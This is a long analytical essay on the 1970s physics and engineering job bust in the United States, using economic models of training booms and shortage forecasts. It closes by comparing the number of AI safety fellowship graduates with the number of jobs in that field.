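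Europhysics News gives Grodzins's reasons. A new PhD was cheap and willing to move, could join an existing team as its youngest member, and had a professor and a department phoning around for him. Many of the experienced physicists were postdoctoral researchers, who numbered about 2,000 and had to find a new position every few years anyway. Others were assistant professors without tenure, or staff at national laboratories such as Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Argonne. In a survey of 202 experienced PhDs who had applied to the placement service, 60% said they used their physics extensively in their current work.

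Grodzins later matched university faculty lists name by name for a paper in the American Physical Society's *Conference on Tradition and Change in Physics Graduate Education* (1975). Physics departments hired between 1,100 and 1,200 new faculty members in the autumn of 1968, mostly to expand. In the autumn of 1973 they hired about half as many, mostly to replace junior people who had left. The chance of promotion stayed close to 60% in departments that awarded doctorates, but assistant professors who were not promoted became less likely to find a faculty post at another school. About two in five found one in the mid-1960s, compared with one in six by the early 1970s. Among those from the ten most prestigious departments, the share fell from about three in four to one in four.

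Departments also grew older. In the year to 1973–74, the number of full professors in doctorate-granting departments rose from 2,249 to 2,350, and the number of assistant professors fell from 1,089 to 981.

### Postdoctoral posts as a waiting room

Many new graduates took temporary research posts. Koch acknowledged that for two or three years department chairmen had been running "holding patterns", keeping people on as graduate students or postdocs until suitable work turned up. This was kind to the individuals, but it also meant that no one could see the size of the job shortage until later.

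The American Institute of Physics followed the physics doctoral class of 1969–70. Of the 1,106 graduates who replied in September 1970, 43% had regular jobs, 26% had temporary postdoctoral posts, 2% were entering military service and 24% had no offer. In February 1971 the institute gathered replies from 537 members of the class, including people registered with its placement service. Of these, 321 had regular jobs, 181 had postdoctoral posts and 35 were unemployed. A third of those with regular jobs were not using their physics training extensively, and 14 were not using it at all.

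A later summary in Physics Today gives a milder figure for the early 1970s. Up to 20% of new PhDs had no job offer when they graduated, but only 2% were unemployed six months later, and the rest had split about equally between permanent jobs and postdoctoral fellowships. The rates probably differ because different people were asked. Either way, unemployment was brief for most new PhDs, but a large share of those who found work took temporary posts.

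Those who stopped at a bachelor's degree were less protected. The institute followed up with 215 graduates who had wanted work in September 1970 but had no offer. By February, 128 of the 203 who replied had jobs, but only 18 of them used their physics extensively. Another 38 were unemployed, and 22 had returned to school after an unsuccessful job search.

### Where the physicists went

By 1973 more than 6,000 physicists with doctorates worked outside physics, according to Grodzins's count for the American Physical Society. Only about 300 physics PhDs nationwide were unemployed. Of those who had left physics, 45% went into engineering, 10% into the biosciences and 6% into computer science. Nearly 1,000 people had left science altogether. Only 13% of those who left physics mainly did basic research, compared with 28% of the physicists who stayed.

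Some of the 6,000 would have left physics even in good times, since physicists had always moved into neighbouring fields. The total also depends on how physics is defined. The American Institute of Physics included medical physics and geophysics, and so found more physicists still in the profession. But Grodzins calculated that if employment had kept growing by just 5% a year, at least 23,000 people with doctorates would have been working as physicists in 1973, compared with the actual figure of about 17,000.

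Of the physicists who graduated in 1970, 14% left the United States. Half of those were foreigners, many of whom might have gone home anyway. But close to 100 American citizens took jobs in Europe, which Grodzins thought was about ten times the normal number. European governments were restricting their own research budgets by then, so Europe could not have taken many more.

At first, a physicist's job prospects depended on their speciality. Koch reported that particle and nuclear physicists had difficulty finding jobs in 1970 and that people in acoustics and optics apparently had none. About 40% of that year's PhDs had written their theses in particle or nuclear physics, neither of which had grown much in the preceding few years. The same spring, Strassenburg reported in *Physics Today* that industrial employers complained that new physicists were overspecialised and looked down on applied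 work. By 1973, though, particle physicists made up 11% of all physics PhDs and 10% of those who had left the field, so people in this fashionable and crowded speciality had not left at an unusual rate.

A few people did very well out of the change. Philip Wyatt had worked on telling nuclear warheads from decoys at a defence think tank in Santa Barbara. In 1968 he founded a company, Science Spectrum, whose laser instruments were soon being tried for testing antibiotics on bacteria. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, Virgil Elings moved from high-energy physics into biomedical instruments and later co-founded a very successful maker of probe microscopes. Mody tells their stories to show that the crisis encouraged experiments that universities now regard as normal. But he chose them because they were remarkable, and physicists who spent the decade in jobs they disliked are less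 likely to have left papers in an archive.

### Aerospace layoffs on the West Coast

For engineers, the bust mainly meant layoffs. The space race was winding down, and the Vietnam War had shifted military demand from missiles back to conventional weapons. California's aerospace industry lost 160,000 jobs in the early 1970s, about 128,000 of them in greater Los Angeles, according to Physics Today's history of the region. In the mid-1960s, scientists, engineers and technical staff had made up nearly a quarter of the workforce at the five biggest companies. If the layoffs fell evenly across occupations, some 40,000 of the lost jobs were technical, but this is only a rough estimate.

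Autonetics, which made missile guidance systems, had bought 1,320 acres in Orange County in 1968 for an expansion. Its architect designed a seven-tiered concrete ziggurat with a million square feet of space. The builders finished it in 1971, after the company's defence contracts had collapsed, and Autonetics never moved in. The federal government took the building in a property swap and gave it to the Internal Revenue Service, among other agencies. (The industry shed a further 150,000 jobs in Southern California between 1988 and 1996.)

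The scientists' job losses were spread more widely. Only 11% of the unemployed scientists in the 1971 survey had last worked in defence and 4% in the space programme, and about as many had come from educational institutions as from industry. In January 1971 the unemployment rate for scientists and engineers together was 3%, the highest for professional workers since the government began keeping these figures in 1958. Physics Today's *Loans for out-of-work scientists proposed* (1971) reported that Senator Edward Kennedy and two congressmen responded with a bill for long-term loans to the jobless.

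Engineers recovered sooner than the size of the layoffs might suggest. Many of them, and some physicists, went into the growing computer industry. The National Academies' *Historical Overview* of the engineering labour market says the surplus was absorbed through several years of economic growth, new energy research, people leaving the profession and later increases in defence spending. It adds that some people probably gave up years of training to take any job they could find. By the early 1980s universities were short of engineering teachers, partly because so few people had pursued doctorates during the slump.

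### Students stop coming

Students responded quickly. First-year graduate enrolment in physics fell from 3,200 in 1969–70 to 2,200 in 1972–73. Those already in training kept finishing their degrees, and about as many physicists received doctorates in the five years from 1969 to 1973 as in the previous nine.

By 1980 the annual number of physics doctorates was 47% below its peak, according to Kaiser, whereas doctorates in all fields had fallen by 8%. Hecht puts the fall in physics at 37%, but he appears to have used rounded totals, while Kaiser used the National Science Foundation's degree tables. Electrical engineering doctorates fell by 47% between 1971 and 1978, from 858 to 451, but bachelor's degrees in the subject fell by only about 20%.

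Physics fell furthest of the fields Kaiser compares, though not by much. Mathematics doctorates declined by 42% and history doctorates by 39%. The Pentagon had not been paying for historians, so its withdrawal can't fully explain the loss of students. The end of draft deferments and the shortage of teaching posts affected every subject, and probably account for some of the fall in physics.

### What a bad first job does to a career

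In *Initial Labor Market Conditions and Long-Term Outcomes for Economists* (2006), the economist Paul Oyer measured how first jobs affected the later careers of PhD economists from seven graduate programmes. Better researchers tend to get better first jobs, so he had to separate the effect of the job from the effect of talent. He did this using the state of the economy at graduation, since people who finish in a recession are presumably about as able as people who finish in a boom. He found that a better first placement led to better posts later on and to more published research.

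The finding about economists probably also applies to physicists who stayed in universities. The effect may even have been stronger for them, because the shortage of physics jobs went on for years, while an economist who graduates in an ordinary recession can try again when it ends. Experimental physicists also depend on their employers for apparatus. The finding applies less well to the thousands who went into engineering or computing, because a count of journal articles would mostly miss their work. A similar effect is plausible in alignment, since a first post at a well-equipped laboratory brings computing power and experienced colleagues that a short grant may not. But alignment has nothing quite like the settled hierarchy of university departments in which economists compete.

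In 2001, 31% of physicists who had received their doctorates between 1971 and 1975 worked in academia, compared with 44% of those with older degrees (Mulvey 2009). Some of that gap may exist only because professors retire later than people in industry and are therefore overrepresented in the oldest group. The share was similarly low for physicists who graduated in 1976–80 (28%) and 1991–95 (30%), so the move away from universities was not limited to people who finished in the worst years.

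## Why do training booms overshoot, and why do forecasts miss it?

Cuts in research budgets explain when the physics bust began, but not why universities were training so many more people than employers would hire once growth ended, or why so few officials predicted the bust. Economists have mostly focused on the delay between enrolling and graduating. The way universities hire also matters, and so does the way scientists and officials came to believe the shortage would never end.

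### The cobweb model

In the cobweb model, students choose a field based on current wages but graduate years later, so supply swings above and below demand. The National Academy of Engineering's *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* (2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 as an example. NASA wanted engineers at once, but training one took about four years, so wages jumped and employers complained of a shortage. The high wages drew more students into engineering. By the time they graduated, there were more of them than employers would hire at that wage, so pay dropped and people began to talk of a glut. Enrolment then fell, which led to the next shortage.

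Two equations are enough for a simple version. Let G be the number of graduates in a cohort, W their starting wage, and t the number of training periods that have passed:

W(t) = A − b × G(t)

G(t+1) = C + d × W(t)

In the wage equation, A is the strength of demand and b is how much each extra graduate lowers the wage. In the entry equation, d is the number of extra students each extra dollar attracts, and C covers everything else that affects enrolment. The market is in balance when each cohort is the same size as the last. If one cohort is too large by some amount, the next is too small by b × d times that amount. The swings therefore die out if b × d is less than 1 and grow if it is more than 1.

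Suppose the market has balanced at 1,500 graduates per cohort, and a fall in demand lowers that balance to 1,000. Each extra graduate lowers the starting wage by $4, and each extra dollar attracts 0.2 of a student, so b × d is 0.8. The 1,500 people already in training still graduate, and the 500 surplus graduates push the wage $2,000 below its new balance. The next cohort is therefore 400 below balance, at 600. That shortage raises the wage to $1,600 above balance, so the following cohort is 1,320, and the one after that is 744. If training takes five years, the cohort graduating fifteen years after a single fall in demand is still about a quarter below balance. With b × d at 1.2, the same four cohorts would be 1,500, 400, 1,720 and 136.

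The labour economist Richard Freeman studied physicists in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975) and fitted a fuller cobweb to engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). The engineering version has these two main equations:

First-year enrolment = a₁ × engineers' starting salary − a₂ × pay in other professions + a₃ × last year's enrolment

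Starting salary = −c₀ × new graduates + c₁ × research and development spending + c₂ × output of durable goods

The first equation includes the previous year's enrolment because students adjust only part of the way each year. *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (Syverson, 1988) reports that Freeman's original, slightly different equations accounted for about 90% of the variation between 1948 and 1967. All the main influences had the expected signs, so enrolment tended to be lower the year after a large class graduated.

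Twenty annual observations are limited evidence on their own. But Syverson extended the analysis to 1986, through a slump and a record boom, and his model still followed enrolment closely. He also tested whether enrolment followed the number of young people, and found that no demographic variable had a significant effect. Engineering enrolment had often fallen while the college-age population was growing.

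The cobweb model fits physics less well. Graduate enrolment fell sharply in the early 1970s, although physicists' nominal pay was still rising. Students were probably reacting to the scarcity of jobs, since pay gave them little reason to leave. In Syverson's similar interpretation of Freeman's engineering results, a large graduating class fills the vacancies and the next students notice fewer openings. This explanation keeps the delay, the most important part of the model, but gives wages a much smaller role.

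A cobweb should also produce a recovery without outside help, because small cohorts make graduates scarce. But in 1980, nine years after the fall began, physics doctorates were still far below their peak. According to *Science21*, physicist Orzel's report of a talk by Kaiser, the next boom came with the Reagan administration's military build-up. Low enrolment may have contributed to that recovery, but new government money seems to have mattered more.

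### Students who look ahead

In the simple cobweb model, students never learn from past cycles. After one or two cycles, however, real students might notice that large classes lead to a crowded job market four years later. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students look ahead fits the American data reasonably well.

The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of the model, which has four equations. In the first, wages depend on demand and the total number of engineers. In the second, the number of new entrants depends on the previous year's entry, the appeal of other professions and the present value of the wages students expect. In the third, the number of engineers equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus those who enter. The fourth links students' decisions to the earnings they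 expect over an engineering career.

Ryoo and Rosen tested several assumptions about how students form expectations, including the cobweb model's assumption that they look only at current wages. They concluded that students looked ahead. Other things being equal, fewer new students entered when many were already enrolled, because they expected more competition at graduation. Supply still responded strongly to demand, but it should swing less than in a simple cobweb model.

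In the worked example, if students could predict the wage perfectly, the cohorts would go from 1,500 straight to 1,000 and stay there. But the first 1,500 would be in the same trouble, because they enrolled before demand fell. Foresight removes the later swings but not the original overshoot, which is what hurt the physicists who graduated in 1970.

There is some indirect support for Ryoo and Rosen in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, which puts the elasticity of supply to specific professions at 2 to 3. In other words, a 1% rise in pay brings 2–3% more people. It puts the elasticity of substitution between more and less educated workers at 1 to 2. If the demand for one profession were about that elastic, a simple cobweb would be unstable, because its swings die out only when supply is less elastic than demand. At the midpoints, each swing would be two-thirds larger than the last,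 and within a few decades engineering schools would have alternated between overflowing and empty. That didn't happen, so something must have damped the swings. (The comparison is rough, since substitution between levels of education is not the same thing as demand for engineers.)

Foresight is one possible explanation, but employers could also find engineers who weren't new graduates. Blank and Stigler (1957) estimated in *A General View of the Technological Professions* that 333,000 people became engineers in the 1940s, while engineering schools produced only 192,100 graduates. Most of the others had learned on the job. Employers could therefore relieve a shortage without waiting four years for a new class, and since 1990 they have also been able to recruit more engineers from abroad on temporary visas. Physics employers had much less of this flexibility, because hardly anyone became a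 scientist without formal study.

Participants in the National Academies workshop gave further reasons why Ryoo and Rosen's model might fit people with doctorates less well. Doctoral training takes longer, so students have to predict wages further ahead. They most need to know when demand will begin to fall, but the turning point shows up in the data only years later. Students may also overestimate their ability and enrol even when they know that typical earnings will be low.

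Research grants cause another difficulty, because a professor with a grant wants graduate students to do the work whether or not anyone will want to hire them afterwards. Federal spending can therefore raise the demand for students without raising the demand for PhDs. A government committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1993) found that research assistantships supported almost two-thirds of the science, engineering and mathematics graduate students who depended mainly on federal money in 1991. Only 6% of all graduate students in these subjects depended mainly on federal fellowships or traineeships, so cutting fellowships when jobs were scarce would have left most of the training system untouched.

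Long training doesn't by itself make a profession volatile. Lawyers also train for several years, but the economist Peter Pashigian, whose work Syverson reviews, concluded that the cobweb model did not describe the market for lawyers. Demand for lawyers depended mainly on the size of the economy, which rarely changes direction as suddenly as a defence budget. Engineers and physicists had both long training and a government customer whose plans could change within a year or two.

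### Hiring depends on growth

Universities can produce a severe job shortage without any change in wages. Suppose they employ 1,000 physics professors, 3% of whom retire each year, and the faculty is growing by 10% a year. Universities hire 130 people that year, 100 for new posts and 30 as replacements. If growth stops, they hire only the 30 replacements. No professor has lost a job, but openings have fallen by 77%. Slowing growth to 5% would cut hiring to 80.

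Meanwhile, professors keep training students. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2014), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, adapted a measure from epidemiology, the average number of people one infected person infects. They estimated that an American engineering professor trains, on average, 7.8 new PhDs in a career. If the number of professorships stays constant, only one of those 7.8, or about 13%, can replace the professor.

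At that rate, the thousand professors in the example would train about 234 PhDs a year. Those graduates would have 130 academic openings a year during the boom and 30 a year afterwards. To hire them all, universities would have to expand their faculty by about 20% a year, doubling it roughly every four years. The example shows how easily professors can train more people than universities can employ, even while universities are expanding quickly. The 7.8 figure can't measure the surplus of 1970, though, because it describes engineering long after the physics bust, and engineers with doctorates often prefer industry.

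The real figures for physics were worse than the example in one respect, because few posts would open through death and retirement. Rapid growth had made the profession young, with more than half of its PhDs under 40, so few people were near retirement. Gruner, an official at the National Science Foundation, used the government's register of scientists to estimate the losses in *Why There Is a Job Shortage*, a June 1970 article. He expected about 650 physicists with doctorates to die or retire between 1968 and 1973, less than 1% of them a year. Over the same period, universities would award about 6,500 physics doctorates.

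He then made assumptions that strongly favoured the graduates. He assumed that a new PhD would replace every physicist who died or retired, even those without a doctorate. He also assumed that college physics faculties would grow in line with undergraduate enrolment and that every new post would go to a new PhD. That produced about 3,700 openings and left up to 2,800 people who would need new jobs outside college teaching. Industry and government had created an estimated 2,100 to 2,300 such jobs in the previous five years, when federal research budgets were growing rapidly. Now they would have to create more, while industry reported that it was not increasing its hiring.

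Gruner concluded that the problem had deeper roots than the current hesitation over federal research spending, and his arithmetic supports him.

Overshooting is also hard to see while a field is growing. Syverson points out that, in Freeman's model, demand that rises every year can absorb each larger class of engineers, so a surplus need not appear. A training programme's success in placing all its graduates during rapid growth is therefore very little evidence of how many it could place if the field stopped growing.

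### The boom as a speculative bubble

Kaiser doubts that the cobweb model can explain the American boom. He calls it a fine model that has worked in many sectors of the labour market, but says no version of it has accurately predicted the overall supply of and demand for American scientists and engineers. He prefers to compare the boom to a speculative bubble, drawing on the economist Robert Shiller.

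Shiller emphasises hype, amplification and feedback. A story draws buyers to an asset, the press and the new buyers spread the story, and the rising price seems to confirm it. In Kaiser's version, the hype was the claim that the Soviet Union trained "two to three times" as many specialists. Physicists and journalists amplified the claim after Sputnik, and Congress responded with the education act of 1958, which funded more students.

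In a cobweb, students respond to a real rise in wages, and the overshoot comes from the delay. In a bubble, the signal that attracts them is exaggerated from the start and gets stronger as people act on it. Gruner describes one way this happened in physics. Departments expanded to meet the demand for new faculty, but much of that demand came from the expansion of graduate teaching, so a large part of academic science was training its own future faculty.

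Students' experience gave them little reason to question this. *Physics manpower*, an American Physical Society panel's summary by Alpher, Fiske and Porter from January 1980, described a generation of physicists who had been used to "automatic careers" and whose greatest difficulty had been choosing among attractive offers.

The bubble model is the best available explanation of why nobody checked. The cobweb model doesn't explain why officials repeated a statistic that its author's own tables contradicted. The bubble model is less convincing as an account of what physicists were worth. A share's value depends on the company's future profits, so a buyer can misjudge it, whereas a physicist's value to the government depended on what the government wanted to do. The demand for physicists doesn't look much like a delusion, since employers paid them well and found work for nearly all of them until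 the mid-1960s.

Declines in other subjects are also a problem for the bubble explanation. Doctorates in mathematics and history fell nearly as far as those in physics, though officials had not been warning of a shortage of historians. Either the enthusiasm extended to higher education as a whole, which is possible, or much of the fall had causes that affected every department.

Kaiser contrasts a bubble, in which the fall is as sharp as the rise, with the S-shaped curve that Derek Price, a historian of science, found in many fields, in which rapid growth slows to a steady state. That would have been a much better ending for established researchers, but a field that follows Price's curve can still overshoot. The thousand professors in the earlier example also settle into a steady state, and newcomers still lose 77% of the openings.

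### What counts as a shortage

Much of the confusion came from the word "shortage", which officials used without defining. In the late 1950s several economists tried to define it. David Blank and George Stigler used a wage test in their 1957 book on scientific personnel. If employers want more engineers than they can find at the going salary, they will bid up engineers' pay relative to other occupations. If relative pay isn't rising, the claim of a shortage is doubtful.

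Syverson cites the economist Lee Hansen, who found that engineers' relative earnings fell from 1946 to 1952. Starting engineers did better from 1953, so there may have been a shortage of engineers later in the 1950s. But wages show no sign of one in 1950, when Smyth told his audience in Cleveland that the lack of scientists was obvious. (Smyth was thinking especially of senior scientists, and a shortage of them would not necessarily show up in the pay of young engineers.) Kuehn and Salzman (2018), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, report that economists studying the period found little evidence of a classic shortage in wages, employment or the number of graduates.

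The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* extends the argument to a free-market conclusion, arguing that the way to get more scientists is to pay them more relative to other workers, and that federal aid to scientific education is a mistake. But higher pay can't produce a trained physicist the same year, and the government was funding much of the demand. Although a wage test can show that a market is tight, it can't determine how many physicists a government should want.

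Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, described a kind of shortage that can last for years in a working market. Employers take time to notice that they can't fill posts at the current salary, and more time to raise it. If demand keeps growing, salaries keep rising without catching up, and some posts stay vacant throughout.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many connected markets. With a single market it becomes quite simple. Let X be the number of vacancies that employers can't fill, and e the number of posts by which demand grows each year at a given salary. Employers raise salaries by k dollars a year for each vacancy. Every extra dollar closes s vacancies, partly by attracting engineers and partly by making employers want fewer. Then:

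Change in X per year = e − (k × s × X)

Vacancies stop rising when X = e ÷ (k × s). If demand grows by 100 posts a year and k × s is 0.5, the shortage settles at 200 vacancies. Faster demand growth makes the shortage larger, and quicker salary increases make it smaller.

If demand then stops growing, the term e becomes zero, and after four years only about 27 of the 200 vacancies are left, even though employers haven't cut any jobs. The shortage was real, but it depended on how fast demand was growing, so it was a poor guide to how many engineers the country would need once demand levelled off. A planner who saw 200 vacancies persist for a decade might reasonably have called the shortage permanent and built new engineering schools.

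When Arrow considered many markets together, he found that rising demand for one kind of specialist raises pay for all the others, even where demand for them is not growing. For example, mathematicians can do some of a physicist's work, so a boom in physics makes mathematicians scarcer. Complaints of shortages in many professions at once may therefore have a single cause.

A shortage is hard to measure if nobody agrees on who belongs to the profession. In 1950 the census counted 540,000 engineers, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the engineering societies estimated 400,000, according to Blank and Stigler. The 1958 Air & Space Forces Magazine article *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* suggested that some people who called themselves engineers were like bookkeepers who called themselves accountants. If estimates of how many engineers there are differ by 140,000, an estimate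 of how many are missing can't be very precise.

### The later cycles

At the end of the 1980s, the National Science Foundation's policy analysts warned that the United States would be short 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2006. Their division titled a 1989 paper *Future Scarcities of Scientists and Engineers*. The number of Americans of college age was falling, and the analysts assumed that science and engineering degrees would fall with it. They added up how far degrees would drop below their mid-1980s level and called the total a shortfall, without estimating how many jobs there would be. The total was not a shortage by Blank and Stigler's definition or by Arrow and Capron's, since both require some estimate of demand.

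The demographic assumption was also doubtful. In 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that career choices and market forces affected the supply of engineers more than population trends did, and Syverson reached a similar conclusion in 1988. Anyone interested could have checked the assumption at the time, as they could have checked the Soviet figures thirty years earlier.

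Then the Cold War ended. Defence budgets shrank, the economy slowed, and in 1992 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the foundation's forecast. By September 1993 the *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* described the market for new scientists, engineers and mathematicians as clearly weak, although their unemployment rates were still well below the national average. The group leaned towards thinking the market would improve once defence cuts ended and the economy recovered, but its members did not all agree. It recommended no cuts to graduate programmes, partly because it wasn't sure the surplus would last.

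Biomedical research went through its own cycle. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of health research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities built laboratories and took on more students and postdoctoral researchers. After 2003 the budget stayed roughly flat, and inflation began to reduce its value. The success rate for research grant applications fell from about three in ten in 2003 to about one in five in 2006.

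This is an example of dependence on growth, since the trouble began when the budget stopped rising. The expansion had brought in more researchers, who then applied for more grants. The biological sciences also held a very large number of newcomers in postdoctoral positions. The National Academies report that more than 80% of new PhDs in these fields went on to postdoctoral study, and point out that counting only students and graduates misses this group.

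Shortage warnings continued. In 2007 the National Academies' *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* urged the country to train more engineers, partly to keep up with the number graduating in China. Kuehn and Salzman find that this recommendation, like those after the Second World War, lacked convincing evidence of unmet demand at home. In 2013 only 38% of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering said they worked as engineers. A genuine shortage should raise pay, but between 2005 and 2014 median pay barely grew in most branches of engineering. The main exception was petroleum engineering, where pay rose sharply.

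In *Falling Behind?* (2014), the demographer Michael Teitelbaum counts five cycles of alarm, boom and bust since the Second World War. He associates them with the postwar decade, Sputnik, the 1980s, the high-technology boom of the late 1990s, and the doubling of the health research budget. In each case, he argues, interested groups raised an alarm, the government or industry expanded the supply of scientists and engineers, and the expansion proved hard to sustain.

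Some researchers dispute that warnings of shortage are usually wrong. Jonathan Rothwell of the Brookings Institution found in *Still Searching* (2014) that employers advertised vacancies requiring scientific and technical skills for more than twice as long as other vacancies. Xue and Larson (2015), in *STEM Crisis or STEM Surplus?*, concluded that there were too many PhDs for the available academic posts but shortages in some parts of industry and government.

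These findings weaken any claim that the country always has enough scientists. They weaken Teitelbaum's account of the cycles less, because a shortage of software developers doesn't help a biologist find a professorship. His count of five cycles is more open to question, because the episodes overlap and happened in different fields for different reasons, so they are not five independent tests of one theory. A historian who looks for alarms that preceded busts may also overlook alarms that were justified.

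### Why good forecasts are rare, and bad ones get attention

One forecaster, Allan Cartter, got the physics bust roughly right. In 1965 he projected the supply of new PhDs and colleges' demand for them as teachers, across all subjects. He estimated that supply would overtake demand by 1968 and that the sellers' market for college teachers would disappear in the early 1970s. He also warned that universities might expand graduate training too far if they relied on the number of degrees awarded in recent years.

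Unlike most forecasters, Cartter could estimate fairly well how many teachers colleges would need in the early 1970s without guessing at future defence budgets, because the students had already been born. But universities and funders had little reason to welcome his conclusions. Gruner writes that people paid too little attention to them, and that it took about two years for many scientists to suspect he was right.

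Evidence from the job market was also hard to interpret. Gruner gives the example of a university that delays a decision on a new assistant professor. The applicant, a postdoc elsewhere, stays in a position that a graduate student at a third university had hoped to take, so one delay worries people at three universities. Nervous applicants then apply more widely, and the number of applications per vacancy rises sharply. Planners who rely on such stories may mistake a pause for a collapse, but if they wait for better statistics, they act too late.

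Careful forecasters also made large mistakes. In *Supply and Demand for Mathematicians and Physicists*, Blank and Stigler (1957) expected about 3.5 million college students in 1965, though they thought a somewhat higher figure was quite possible. The figures Gruner used show 6.2 million undergraduates by the autumn of 1967, and two more years of growth can't explain most of the difference. Blank and Stigler were about right on the number of young people but badly underestimated the share who would go to college.

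Gruner was more accurate about the surplus of 1968–73 than about what followed. He thought another sellers' market could come by the late 1970s if the number of new PhDs fell by 200 or 300 a year, and warned that rushing into policies that would have been wise four or five years earlier would only "compound the error". Students did cut back drastically, as he feared, and the number of new PhDs fell by far more than 200 or 300 a year, yet good academic jobs remained hard to find. He had assumed that faculties would grow in line with enrolment, but by 1973 physics departments were hiring mostly to replace people who had left.

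He also wrote that he did not expect to see any unemployed physicists with doctorates. Within two years, 1.8% of physicists with doctorates were out of work.

Economic models don't remove this difficulty. Freeman's equations explain engineering enrolment well when economists use actual government research spending. To forecast enrolment ten years ahead, they must first forecast that spending, which depends on wars, elections and rival powers. The 1993 working group observed that a few years earlier no one would have predicted the end of the Cold War. It thought accurate forecasts of shortages or surpluses several years ahead would probably never be possible, although projections could still help explain causes and signal large changes.

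Ryoo and Rosen conclude that the government shouldn't subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless it knows more about the future market than the people in it. No official in 1958 could commit Congress to a research budget for 1970, even though the government was the largest buyer of physics and presumably knew its own plans. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, warned that adding workers will destabilise the market unless there are also more jobs at least ten years later.

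In 2000, the National Research Council reviewed half a century of attempts to forecast the job market for scientists. Its panel of economists, statisticians and policy specialists concluded that "accurate forecasts have not been produced". Participants in its workshop thought the most useful forecast would identify turning points, so that students could learn of a coming fall in demand before they enrolled, but they thought this was probably unachievable.

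## Is alignment training outrunning the jobs for its graduates?

Alignment has no equivalent of the government register of scientists that Gruner could consult when he estimated the surplus of physicists in 1970, so comparing graduates with jobs requires rough estimates. By those estimates, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, while the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. If both estimates were right and every fellow wanted a job, employers would have to hire about twice as many people in one year as they already employed.

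That comparison is too crude, because the first number probably includes many people on part-time programmes and the second leaves out many researchers. Better assumptions shrink the gap considerably but don't close it.

### Who is finishing fellowships

The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows comes from *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), which doesn't list the programmes behind it. The best-known ones are much too small to produce that many. MATS (2026) announced a move to three cohorts a year of about 120 fellows each, or 360 people. Pivotal Research (2026) runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time. Astra, a fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, lasts five months (Isaac O, 2026, *Astra Fellowship 2027*). Even if Astra and the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI were each as large as MATS, these five programmes would train only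 about 1,500 people a year.

Many of the others probably attend less intensive programmes such as SPAR, which is part-time and unpaid. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* put SPAR's latest round at more than 80 projects. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts programmes by how much preparation they expect, with MATS, Astra and the two companies' fellowships at the top and SPAR and Pivotal one level down. One reader objected that this grouped SPAR with competitive, full-time, paid fellowships. The total for 2026 has the same weakness as the Soviet graduate counts of the 1950s, which combined correspondence students with full-time ones.

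Competition for places is severe. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) records 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 cohort. 804 applicants reached the stage where they could choose mentors, mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants. Pivotal typically accepts about 3%, and Zurek finds that many fellowships accept an even smaller share.

MATS therefore had about 17 applicants for every offer, close to the 20 physicists per advertised job at the 1971 placement service. This ratio is an equally poor measure of surplus, because the same people apply to several programmes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant writing as yeedrag reports spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application, and recommends putting effort into its general form because most of the answers can be reused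 in other applications. Rejected applicants also reapply, and almost all the rejection letters collected for *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* encouraged them to do so.

Acceptance rates can also stay level while the number of graduates rises quickly. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and a commenter on *Should I apply to a 3–5% acceptance rate fellowship* roughly guesses that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes have barely changed in about two years because capacity grew along with interest. If that is right, applicants in 2025 would have faced similar odds to those in 2024, but about two and a half times as many Pivotal fellows would have been looking for their next post.

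According to Zurek, many fellowships admit fewer people than they have capacity for. She thinks reviewers with thousands of applications and very little time for each probably miss good candidates. Programmes may also prefer to leave a place empty than use a mentor's time on someone they doubt. Either way, more applications wouldn't automatically produce more fellows.

### How many people work in the field

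*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the most detailed headcount. McAleese listed AI safety organisations and estimated each one's size from its website. He counted 620 full-time-equivalent staff at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations working on policy, governance and other non-technical questions, which he rounded to 600 and 500. His estimates for 2022 had been 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. He put annual growth at 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

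Critics pointed out that McAleese counted only staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that many people do similar research elsewhere. One critic, who worked on technical safety at a university, confirmed that the count missed people there. McAleese agreed. He also overcounted in some places. His table lists Apart Research twice, with 10 FTE and then 40, and includes 20 people at MATS. The non-technical table lists 25 FTE at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

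His figures for the largest AI companies look especially low. He counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a newer count for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce. Roughly 200 of them were at OpenAI. But the summary doesn't define a safety job, and some of the 373 may moderate content or write policy.

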